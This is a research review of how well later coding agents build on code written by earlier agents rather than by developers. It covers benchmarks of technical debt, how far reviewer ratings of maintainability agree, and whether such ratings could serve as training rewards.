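Pan and colleagues built their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, from the histories of 50 Python projects. It has 100 sequences of three changes each, kept in their original order. Before using a sequence, they applied the developers' three patches one after another and checked that the tests for earlier changes kept passing, apart from a few that a later change deliberately made obsolete. If one of the remaining tests fails after an agent makes a later change, the agent must have caused the failure.

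An agent works through the three tasks in a row, keeping whatever code it wrote, even if a change failed. It also attempts the second and third tasks from the developers' code. Each attempt starts in a fresh session, so only the code carries over. For each later task, let $Y^A$ be 1 if the agent succeeds from its own code and 0 if not, and let $Y^D$ be the same for the developers' code. The cost of building on agent code is the average

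$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[Y^A - Y^D]$$

Both runs of the first task start from identical code, so the +1.8-point difference between them (95% range 0.0 to 3.7) is due to chance.

Five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, each ran with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which gave 1,996 pairs of later tasks. All ten combinations solved fewer later tasks when they started from their own code, by an average of 5.6 points (range 4.1 to 7.2). The loss grew to 14.0 points when an attempt also had to leave all earlier tests passing.

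The loss looks very different depending on whether the inherited code passed the earlier tests:

| Later tasks | Number | Change in solving the new task | New task solved and all earlier tests pass: developers' code → agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | −5.6 | 33.6% → 19.6% |
| Inherited code fails an earlier test | 1,349 | −7.6 | 23.7% → 1.9% |
| Inherited code passes all earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 | 54.3% → 56.6% |
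| Same, without tasks that were already solved | 619 | −1.1 | 54.3% → 57.0% |

Part of the fall from 23.7% to 1.9% is built into the measure, since an agent that starts with a failing test has to repair it to succeed. The new task alone avoids this problem, and agents still solved it 7.6 points less often when the inherited code had failures. Weighting the two groups by size shows where the overall loss arises:

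$$\frac{1349 \times 7.6 + 647 \times 1.4}{1996} \approx 5.1 + 0.5 = 5.6$$

About nine-tenths of the loss therefore comes from tasks where the agent inherited failing tests.

In one sequence, a failure spread from one task to the next. The agent first had to add a function that reads a patch from a string. It split the string into lines in a way that dropped the line endings, and the hidden tests failed. Next, it had to make a related part of the program accept strings too. It solved this task when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own code, it found its earlier line-splitting logic, reused it and failed.

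In the last row of the table, agents scored 2.7 points higher when they started from their own code, with a range of −0.5 to +6.1. Pan and colleagues conclude that this excludes a disadvantage of more than half a point. That holds for the stricter measure, which also counts earlier tests. On the new task alone, agents scored 1.1 points lower, with a range of −3.8 to +1.6, so agent code could still lower the next agent's score by nearly four points.

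The tasks in this group are also easier. Agents that started from the developers' code solved 54% of them, compared with 24% of the tasks where the agents' own code had failures. Agent code that barely passed the tests on a hard task might be worse to build on, but this group contains much less of it.

Hard-to-extend code does turn up in individual cases. In a project for reading schedules, an agent had to make a Python 2 program work in Python 3. The project's developers defined replacements once, for the whole file, for the names that Python 3 lacks. The agent instead changed only the code that the task used. Its patch passed the tests for that task and the next one. By the third task, the file contained newer code from the project's history that relied on the developers' definitions, and 8 of 10 tests failed because the names did not exist. In a real project, whoever added the newer code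 would probably have noticed the missing names immediately.

In 36 cases, the agent failed when it started from agent-written code that had passed, but succeeded when it started from the developers' code. In 53 cases, the reverse happened. Pan and colleagues tested whether six properties of the earlier change predicted the 36 failures, including its size, its complexity and the number of other parts of the program it affected. None did, though with 36 cases the test could detect only a strong effect. When agents succeeded from both starting points, they used only about 3% more tokens on their own code.

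### Why the two experiments disagree

In both experiments, complexity and similar measures predict very little, and the overall losses are almost the same size. The results differ for inherited code that passes its tests.

| | Patel and colleagues | Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 78, in 10 languages | 50, all Python, median 1,744 lines |
| The agent's earlier work | Rewriting functions from a detailed description | One or two real tasks |
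| Tasks in a row | 2 | 3 |
| Inherited code that fails earlier tests | Excluded | 68% of later tasks |
| Check on luck | None | First task, run twice from the same code |
| Change in success when inherited code passes | About −5 | −1.1 for the new task, +2.7 with earlier tests |

Luck is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because human code came out ahead by 292 to 162 in CodeThread, although single figures there, such as the 13.1-point fall, are hard to interpret without a baseline. Chain length doesn't explain it either. Longer chains should make debt worse, but the experiment with longer chains found no loss from code that passed.

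Test coverage is a better explanation. In SWE-Maintain, code passes if it meets the hidden tests for the agent's own earlier tasks, which check exactly what the agent was asked to do. In CodeThread, it passes if it meets the project's existing tests, which may barely exercise the rewritten functions. More differences in behaviour can therefore go undetected, like the menu option that stopped a dialog from opening. Tests written for those functions would have caught many of these differences.

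CodeThread's choice of tasks also favours human code. It excluded a task if the agent's rewrite also fixed the follow-on issue, even though agent code would have helped there. Patel and colleagues say that most tasks survived the filters, but on SWE-bench Verified only 186 to 233 of the 441 usable tasks reached the comparison, depending on the model. In SWE-Maintain, agents had already solved only 10 of the 647 later tasks, and removing them changed little.

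Project size probably matters too. An agent can read a 1,744-line project in full, so it can easily find a second date parser there. SWE-bench includes projects as large as Django, where an agent sees only the files it opens. SWE-Maintain's small projects therefore make it poorly suited to detecting harm from forgotten copies, and it does not count copies anyway. The two experiments also used different models, and the ones in CodeThread are older.

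Both designs favour the developers' code. The follow-on tests come from the project's own history, so they depend on the developers' function names and error behaviour. In SWE-Maintain, 26% of the inherited failures involved missing names or mismatched parameters. Models may also have seen the developers' code in training. The gap in CodeThread would probably shrink if the tests were written by someone who had worked only with the agent's version.

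### Failed tests already cost reward

Much of the debt in SWE-Maintain consists of failed tests, which outcome rewards already penalise. At the second task, the inherited code has a failing test only if the agent's change for the first task failed that task's hidden tests. Agents solved about 43% of the first tasks, so about 57% of the second tasks started from a change that an outcome reward would have scored 0. In 28% of cases of inherited failure, the agent had produced no valid change for the previous task.

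By subtraction, nearly 80% of third tasks started from code that failed an earlier test. Some of these failures came from a second change that broke the first one's behaviour. A reward catches that only if the second task's pass-to-pass tests include the first task's tests. They normally would in a real project, because developers add new tests when they merge a fix. A training environment that chains tasks can do the same by keeping every earlier test in the verifier.

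A reviewed project would also inherit far fewer failures than these agents did. Teams don't usually merge a patch that does nothing and then carry on as if it had worked. The 14.0-point loss describes an agent that nobody checks, while the gap for code that passed is closer to what a team with good tests would see. (Training on follow-on success would have less to detect in that code too. By the earlier rule of thumb, a 1.1-point gap takes about 33,000 runs per patch instead of 1,300.)

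The changed error handling in CodeThread is harder to penalize with a reward, because each agent's version passed all the tests. Adding tests for bad input would catch some of these changes. A copied helper, like the one in the copy patch, is even harder to penalize.

### Longer chains

Three tasks may be too few for bad structure to cause trouble. In SlopCodeBench, by Orlanski and colleagues, each problem has three to eight stages, and the agent builds on its own code from one stage to the next. The agent sees only the specification for each stage, not the tests.

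A stage counts as *strictly* solved if all its tests pass, including those from earlier stages, and as solved *in isolation* if the new tests pass. Its *core* is solved if the tests of behaviour stated in the specification pass. Of the 196 stages, GPT 5.5, the best model in the paper, solved 14.8% strictly, 28.1% in isolation and the core of 66.8%. It therefore passed all the new tests in about 55 stages, but failed tests from earlier stages in 26 of them. No model solved any problem from start to finish.

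Agents also solved fewer stages as the problems went on. They solved the core of 64.6% of first stages and 35.5% of last stages, while the cost per stage rose 2.2 times. Orlanski and colleagues cite another benchmark, which chains 98 development milestones, where pass rates fell from 80% to 38%. But later stages may simply be harder. Separating that from the effect of agent-written code would require also running the later stages from clean code, as SWE-Maintain does.

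In the benchmark, erosion, the share of complexity packed into complex functions, had practically no correlation with passing the next stage (−0.018) and a correlation of 0.167 with that stage's cost. Lines of code correlated more strongly with both, at −0.212 for passing and 0.502 for cost. Sjøberg and colleagues also found that size mattered more than code smells for human maintainers. The benchmark's programs grow with each stage, though, so some of the link with size may only reflect that later stages are harder.

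*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) follows real projects over longer periods. Each of its 100 tasks starts from an old version of a Python project and aims for a version that is, on average, 233 days and 71 commits newer. One agent studies the failing tests and writes up to five requirements. A second agent then changes the code but may not run any tests. They repeat this for up to 20 rounds.

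Their score gives more weight to later rounds. Let $a_i$ be the share of the gap in passing tests that the agents have closed after round $i$, which becomes negative if they have broken more tests than they fixed. Over $N$ rounds, the score is

$$e = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\gamma^i a_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\gamma^i}$$

Suppose one pair of agents closes 60% of the gap in the first round and then stalls for two rounds, and another reaches 20%, 60% and 100% over the three rounds. With $\gamma = 1$, both score 0.6. With $\gamma = 2$, the weights are 2, 4 and 8, and the pair that kept improving scores 0.77 while the other stays at 0.6.

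Most of the 20 models broke a previously passing test in more than three-quarters of the tasks. Only two Claude Opus models avoided this in more than half of the tasks. The agent that changed the code could not run tests, so agents in an ordinary setup would probably do better. Breakages became more frequent over successive rounds for 12 of the 20 models, but this is weak evidence of mounting debt because it is close to an even split.

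Chen and colleagues also compared the agents' code with the developers' on tasks that the agents solved. All 20 models did worse on the maintainability index, a formula that combines complexity and size, although 15 did better on Pylint's style checks. The agents' patches were also shorter than the developers'. These results don't show that the lower index made later rounds harder, because they describe the finished code and no run starts from the developers' intermediate versions.

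The models' rankings changed when later rounds counted for more. MiniMax, GPT and DeepSeek models dropped, while Kimi, GLM and Qwen models rose. Chen and colleagues suspect that this reflects differences in how the companies train their models. They may be right, but the companies' training methods differ in many ways, and the study has no information about the rewards they used.

### Asking for cleaner code

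If messy structure makes later agents do worse, cleaner code should help them. Orlanski and colleagues tried this by prompting agents to avoid giant functions, deep nesting, needless checks and trivial wrappers.

| Model | Erosion, without → with the prompt | Strictly solved | Solved in isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 11.2% → 11.2% | 26.0% → 23.5% |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 10.7% → 9.2% | 23.5% → 25.5% |
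| GPT 5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% | 28.1% → 24.0% |

Erosion fell by a third to more than a half, but strict success never rose. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the structure themselves. However, the prompt may have hurt performance in other ways. For example, an agent told to avoid extra checks may leave out some that the hidden tests require.

An older study, *MaintainCoder* (2025), got a different result on much shorter programs. Wang, Ling and colleagues built a system of several agents that analyse the requirements, then choose and revise a design before writing any code. They then changed the requirements of programming puzzles, for example by adding a feature or a new data format, and had one fixed model, GPT-4o-mini, update each program. With five tries per puzzle, GPT-4o-mini succeeded on 50.5% of the mixed-difficulty puzzles when the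 design agents had written the program, and on 35.5% when it had written the program alone.

The design agents also wrote more programs that solved the original puzzles correctly, 48% against 44%, so some of the gain comes from inheriting fewer bugs. The 15-point gain is much larger than that 4-point difference, which suggests that structure also helped. When DeepSeek-V3 wrote the programs, the gain was only 3 points on the same puzzles, though it was 15 on one set of competition problems. Structure may help a weak maintainer such as GPT-4o-mini more than it helps the agents of 2026, which can read and rework a whole small program.

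Wang and colleagues also found that structural measures gave conflicting results. On one set of problems, a rival system raised the maintainability index from 57.8 to 66.1, which should mean better code, but also raised cyclomatic complexity from 6.1 to 7.3, which should mean worse code. Success after the change barely moved, from 24.2% to 25.0%. Their preferred measure, the percentage of lines that the update changes, is also flawed. The design agents' programs needed changes to 29% of their lines, compared with 140% for GPT-4o-mini's, but the number of changed lines was similar, at 19 and 17 respectively. The design agents' percentage was lower because their programs were longer.

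### Newer models

Snorkel AI, a company that helped to fund SlopCodeBench, keeps a leaderboard that includes models released after the paper. An earlier version of Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* had GPT 5.5 in first place, with 14.3% of stages strictly solved and an erosion of 0.49. The later version from Snorkel AI has these results:

| Model and effort setting | Strictly solved | Solved in isolation | Erosion | Cloned lines |
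|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 0.56 | 1.9% |
| GPT 6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 29.1% | 0.70 | 1.2% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, extra high | 14.3% | 32.1% | 0.66 | 4.7% |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 0.70 | 8.5% |

GPT 6 Astra strictly solved four more of the 196 stages than GPT 5.5, but its code was more eroded, ending the steady improvement in erosion from GPT 5.2 Codex to GPT 5.5. In every row, about half of the stages solved in isolation still broke something from an earlier stage, much as with GPT 5.5.

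The share of cloned lines in code written by OpenAI's models has fallen from 9.7% for GPT 5.2 Codex to 4.7% for GPT 5.5 and under 2% for GPT 6 Astra. The drop from GPT 5.5 to GPT 6 Astra is less certain than the earlier one, because Snorkel AI seems to have changed how it counts another kind of wasteful code between the two versions. The count would also miss code that does the same job but is written differently, such as a second date parser.

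## Can a reviewer score long-term maintainability from a single change?

The simplest way to include maintainability in a reward is to have a person or a model score each finished patch. The score can be wrong because the patch may not contain the information that determines how hard the code will be to maintain, or because reviewers may disagree about the information it does contain. Adding reviewers reduces the error from disagreement, but it can't supply the missing information.

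### What a change leaves out

A reviewer of the copy patch sees `report.py` gain a short, sensibly named function and a line that calls it. The change doesn't show the existing helper, `parse_date`, because the patch doesn't touch `dates.py`, where the helper is defined. The same patch would be a good one in a project with no date parser, so a reviewer who reads only the changed lines has to give it the same score in both cases.

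A reviewer also can't tell from the change how often the date rule will be revised. In the earlier loan example, a copy left the project 2 hours ahead if the logic never changed again and 3 hours behind after ten changes. A reviewer who thinks the two outcomes equally likely should expect a loss of half an hour, and will be off by 2.5 hours whichever happens.

Reviewers distort a reward more by missing an existing helper function than by being uncertain about the future. If they are right on average, their wrong guesses about the future partly cancel out over thousands of tasks. But reviewers who don't see the helper make the same error every time, because they score each copy of it as a useful new function.

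About half of the review comments in *AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) required looking beyond the changed lines. The study collected 1,505 comments on 200 pull requests, and 80 software engineers judged how much of the project a reviewer would need to see to make each one. They judged that 34% needed the rest of the file and 15% needed other files or the pull request's description. Models wrote 1,114 of the comments, so these shares partly reflect what models notice.

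*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) examined 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests, all written by people, and found that 6.5% name an existing function, file or folder that the pull request did not change. In one, an agent had edited documentation, and the reviewer suggested giving more prominence to a different function, defined in a file the agent had not changed.

The true share is probably higher than 6.5%, because Farrag's program looks for names and would miss a comment like "we already have a helper for this". But many of the comments it finds have nothing to do with duplication.

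Such comments are more common in larger projects. The odds rise by a factor of 1.35 with each tenfold increase in the number of code files, which would raise a 6.5% share to about 8.6%. The pattern is similar for human pull requests in the same projects. Human reviewers therefore bring knowledge of the project that a grader given only the changed lines lacks.

### Redundant code and friendly comments

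Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, measured how closely new functions resemble ones that a project already has. They used a model that turns each function into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the code does, so that a rewritten helper can still match the original. For a pull request $P$, with new functions $F_{new}$ and existing functions $F_{base}$, the redundancy score is

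$$\text{MRS}(P) = \max_{f \in F_{new}} \; \max_{g \in F_{base}} \cos\big(v(f), v(g)\big)$$

where $v(f)$ is the vector for function $f$, and the cosine is close to 1 when two vectors point the same way. If a pull request adds `to_date`, with a similarity of 0.95 to `parse_date`, and a formatting function that resembles nothing closely, its score is 0.95. Huang and colleagues excluded functions that a developer had only moved or renamed.

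In 617 pull requests to crewAI, a Python project, the average score was 0.2867 for agents and 0.1532 for people, a ratio of 1.87. Agents therefore seem to reimplement existing logic more often than people do, the type of repetition that text-matching tools miss. Calculating the score requires every function in the project, so a reviewer who saw only the change could not have calculated it.

However, the ratio doesn't mean that agents duplicate 1.87 times as many functions. Scores for agents and people differ mainly between 0.3 and 0.8, where two functions may look alike without doing the same job. Using the maximum also raises scores for pull requests that add many functions. If each new function had a 10% chance of closely resembling an old one, a pull request that added five would have a 41% chance of a high score. Huang and colleagues do not adjust for this, and their result comes from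 a single project.

Huang and colleagues also used a program to classify reviewers' comments by emotion. Comments on agents' pull requests were more often neutral, joyful or sad, while comments on people's pull requests more often showed anger, disgust, fear or surprise. The researchers conclude that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less watchful, so redundancy builds up unnoticed.

That may be true, but the two results come from different sets of pull requests. The emotion analysis covers 3,858 pull requests across many Python projects, while the redundancy scores cover only the 617 from crewAI. Huang and colleagues did not check whether reviewers wrote different comments on the more redundant pull requests.

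The tone of a comment is also a poor measure of maintainability. "Could you call `parse_date` here?" is neutral but identifies the exact fault, while "Nice, thanks!" under the copy patch is joyful and gives no information about the code. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their program, trained on general English, may misread technical discussion. Reviewers may also be less likely to get angry with a bot than with a colleague.

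In *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) used a program trained on software engineering text to study the sentiment of comments on five agents' pull requests. Cursor's pull requests received the largest share of negative comments, yet they had the second-highest merge rate, 65%. Copilot's received mostly neutral comments and had the lowest merge rate, 43%. They warn against treating sentiment as a measure of quality, because negative comments often concern presentation, and neutral comments on unmerged pull requests may only mean that nobody was very interested.

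Only 7,408 of the 33,596 pull requests in the data got any comment from a reviewer, so most have no tone to measure. Merging is not a reliable sign of careful review either. Projects merged 83% of Codex's pull requests, and the median time from opening to closing was 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Developers may have read the code in Codex before opening the pull request, but a minute is too short to search a large project for a second date parser.

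### How closely do experts agree?

*Defining a Software Maintainability Dataset* (Schnappinger, Fietzke and Pretschner, 2020) is the largest study of expert ratings. Seventy professionals gave 1,976 ratings to files from nine Java projects, which produced labels for 519 files, each rated by at least three people. The raters used a four-point scale to show how strongly they agreed with five statements about each file, such as "This code is easy to read" and "Overall, this code is maintainable".

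In 73.4% of the 2,872 pairs of ratings of the same file, the raters differed on at least one of the five statements. This figure makes the disagreement look larger than it is, because two people who independently matched on each statement 77% of the time would still differ on at least one in 73% of cases. In 17.2% of pairs, the answers differed by more than one point per statement on average. One expert answered 1, 1, 3, 4, 1 for a file that another rated 4, 3, 1, 1, 4, which is nearly the opposite.

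Schnappinger and colleagues combined the ratings of each file into a consensus, giving more weight to raters who seemed more reliable. In *Replication and Extension of Schnappinger’s Study on Human-level Ordinal Maintainability Prediction*, Bertrand, Ciappelloni and colleagues (2023) report that a typical expert chose the same one of the four levels as the consensus 70% of the time. Cohen's kappa was 0.53, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. These figures somewhat overstate agreement because each expert's own ratings helped to form the consensus.

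On the simpler question of whether a file is maintainable or not, the average expert scores only slightly higher than a rule that calls every file maintainable. *Ghost Echoes Revealed* (2024) reports an average expert F1 score of 0.88 out of 1. F1 combines how many of the maintainable files an expert finds with how often the expert is right when calling a file maintainable. Bertrand and colleagues found that the rule gets 0.87, because about 78% of the 304 files with public ratings count as maintainable.

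Bertrand and colleagues tested a rule that calls a file maintainable if it has fewer than 275 lines. They scored it by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of the good files from the bad. With all projects pooled, the rule scored 0.84 and the average expert scored 0.83, though possibly not on the same files. The rule's score fell to 0.67 when they scored each project separately. Much of what experts agree on when they see a file by itself may therefore be its length, which a tool can count. Length is still a reasonable guide, since size predicted maintenance time well in the study by Sjøberg and colleagues.

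Schnappinger and colleagues say these ratings can't capture duplication across files. The raters saw each file alone, because showing them its surroundings would have taken too long. A file that contained `to_date` would have looked fine to all of them.

Raters from the same company agree more. In one participating company, only 9.9% of pairs differed by more than one point per statement, compared with 17.2% overall. In *Assessing Consensus of Developers’ Views on Code Readability* (Sergeyuk, Lvova and colleagues, 2024), ten Java developers at the software company JetBrains rated 30 short AI-written programs. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly, was 0.78 for readability and 0.81 for whether the code needed refactoring. An earlier group from many companies had agreed much less. Sergeyuk and colleagues suspect that shared habits explain the difference, though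 they also changed how they calculated agreement.

Agreement between people judging whole pull requests can be very low. In *VeeReview* (2026), people labelled 25 pull requests by whether each piece of implementation work came with matching checks, and their kappa was 0.154. They weren't judging maintainability, but they were reading the same kind of material a maintainability reviewer would.

### What more raters can fix

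Averaging several raters makes a score more dependable, and the Spearman-Brown formula predicts by how much. If the scores of two single raters correlate at $r$, the averages of two separate panels of $k$ raters correlate at

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

Suppose that two reviewers' scores correlate at only 0.3. The average scores of two three-person panels would then correlate at 0.9 / 1.6 = 0.56, and those of two nine-person panels at 2.7 / 3.4 = 0.79. Averaging the scores of enough reviewers can therefore give a consistent result even when individual reviewers agree weakly.

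The formula can also estimate a single rater's reliability from a panel's. An intraclass correlation can describe either one rater or the average of a panel, and Sergeyuk and colleagues don't make clear which they used. If their 0.78 describes the average of all ten developers, a single developer's reliability would be only 0.78 / (10 − 9 × 0.78) = 0.26.

A steady score can still be wrong. Suppose that the average of an endless panel would correlate at 0.4 with what the code really costs later. (The 0.4 is invented.) A smaller panel's correlation with the cost is then 0.4 times the square root of its reliability:

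| Raters | Reliability of the average | Correlation with later cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| 9 | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| 27 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| Endless | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Going from nine raters to 27 triples the work and adds 0.02. Adding more raters can't raise the figure above 0.4, because that limit depends on what the raters can see and know. A panel that reads only the changed lines gives the same average score to the copy patch and to its twin in a project with no date parser, whether the panel has three members or 300.

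The formula also assumes that raters make independent mistakes. Nine runs of the same model share its training and biases, so averaging them helps less than the formula predicts. Nine people would be more independent but far too slow for training. Xiaomi's large runs use about 25,000 attempts per update, so with nine ratings per attempt, each update would need about 225,000 human reviews.

### Reviewers find faults that tests miss

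One reason to think reviewers can judge maintainability is that much of their feedback is about it. In a 2009 study by Mäntylä and Lassenius, as summarised by Farrag, most of the defects that reviewers found, both in companies and among students, affected how easily people could understand and change the code, not what users would see. A 2014 study by Beller and colleagues of two open-source projects found that reviews led to more maintainability changes than functional fixes. Another study that Farrag cites found that reviewers in OpenStack, a large cloud-computing project, pointed out signs of architectural decay, including duplicated functionality, and that developers addressed most of their comments.

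Review comments on agents' code have a somewhat different mix. Haider and Zimmermann, whose work Farrag also describes, sorted such comments into twelve themes. Functional correctness was the most common, followed by refactoring, documentation and style. None of the themes covers knowledge of the wider project, such as which helper functions already exist, but a model assigned the labels and could have labeled a comment about reuse as refactoring.

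METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is the most direct comparison of tests and reviewers. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, reviewed 296 patches by AI models without being told where each came from. They either accepted each patch or asked for changes, giving as the main reason that it didn't fix the issue properly, broke other code, or was poor-quality code.

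METR also gave the maintainers 47 original human patches, all of which the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

Maintainers also noticed differences that the tests missed. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each had 60 to 63 test-passing patches to review, from 95 issues, so they did almost equally well on the tests. But the maintainers found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of Anthropic's models, and most of the improvement from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality. This is good evidence that outcome rewards leave quality out, although some rejected patches had functional faults that better tests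 could have caught.

The 68% shows how noisy a yes-or-no decision is. Experienced maintainers rejected about 15 of 47 patches that their own projects had already accepted. Some of that could come from the artificial setting, since the maintainers had no automated checks, and standards may have risen since the originals were merged. Graded judgements were steadier, with about 85% of the human patches rated at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. This suggests that a reward should use a scale instead of an accept-or-reject decision.

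METR cautions that the agents, unlike human contributors, had one attempt and could not respond to feedback, and that better prompting might fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the figure of one half may be out of date.

A decision to merge also depends on more than the code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners about pull requests written with AI. Respondents said they look for a clear reason for the change, evidence that it works beyond passing automated checks, and someone who will take responsibility for it after the merge. A careful reviewer could therefore reject maintainable code because nobody will own it, or accept a duplicated helper function from a trusted colleague. Either decision would mislead a model trained to judge maintainability from merge records.

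Review also gets harder as changes grow. A study of Microsoft that Farrag cites found that the share of useful comments falls as a change touches more files.

### Models as reviewers

A model can review every attempt in a training run and search the whole project each time. In 2026, several teams tested how well models do this and got mixed results.

Models and people tend to notice different things when they review code. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT reviewed 179 pull requests on which people had already suggested 447 quality improvements. It raised only 10% of the same points, but about 40% of its many other suggestions were meaningful. A low match with human comments therefore partly reflects what the human reviewers missed.

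Giving the model more of the project doesn't reliably help. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) tested eight models on 350 pull requests with real review comments. Given the change and a short summary, the models found 15% to 31% of the issues reviewers had raised. All eight did worse when Kumar added surrounding code and information about tests. Performance fell most on issues that depend on unchanged code in the same file, which the extra material should have made easier to find. But the fullest version contained only about 2,500 tokens, far less than a whole project, so the experiment doesn't show how a model would do if it could explore the code freely.

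*Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (2026) reports the opposite result. On 1,438 reviews of Go code, models did best when given both neighbouring code and similar code from past changes. The kind of context seems to matter more than the amount.

Zhang and colleagues compared models given only the change, its title and its description with the same models running inside Claude Code, which can search and open any file in the project.

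| Reviewer | Comments per patch | Comments that matched a known issue | Known issues found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, change only | 1.72 | 8.7% | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, whole project | 0.09 | 39.9% | 10.1% |
| GPT-5.2, change only | 2.35 | 7.0% | 47.1% |
| GPT-5.2, whole project | 0.11 | 9.9% | 3.0% |

With access to the project, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote far fewer comments, and a much larger share of them were right, but it missed about 90% of the known issues. GPT-5.2 also wrote far fewer comments, but was hardly more accurate. As a source of reward, a grader that seldom comments would leave most patches with a copied helper unpenalized, while one that raises mostly false alarms would penalize good patches.

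Zhang and colleagues built most of this test's answer key from comments by six models, which engineers then checked. All five models they tested were among the six, so a model gets credit for raising points it had helped to put in the key. Some of the issues labelled as needing the whole project may not need it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 39% of them from the change alone, though some of those may have been lucky guesses.

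Neither Kumar nor Zhang and colleagues report how often a model notices that a new function repeats an old one, which matters most for the copy patch. An open-ended request to review the change may also be a poor way to find out. A grader could instead run the search that Huang and colleagues built, which lists the closest existing function for every new one. Almost any reviewer shown `to_date` and `parse_date` side by side could see that they do the same job, but would still have to judge whether they should be allowed to diverge.

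### Checking scores against later work

Agreement among reviewers, or between a model and a reviewer, doesn't show that their scores predict later maintenance work. Schnappinger and colleagues chose older releases of some projects so that other researchers could compare the experts' ratings with the work that followed.

A quicker test could use patches written by agents. Reviewers would score pairs of passing patches for the same task, with some seeing only the change and others seeing the whole project and a list of similar functions. Agents or people would then carry out follow-on tasks on both patches, including tasks that change any duplicated logic. Any advantage the second group of reviewers had in predicting the outcomes would show how much the missing information matters. The test would have to be large, because success on later tasks differed by only about five percentage points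 between agent-written and human-written code in the experiments described earlier.
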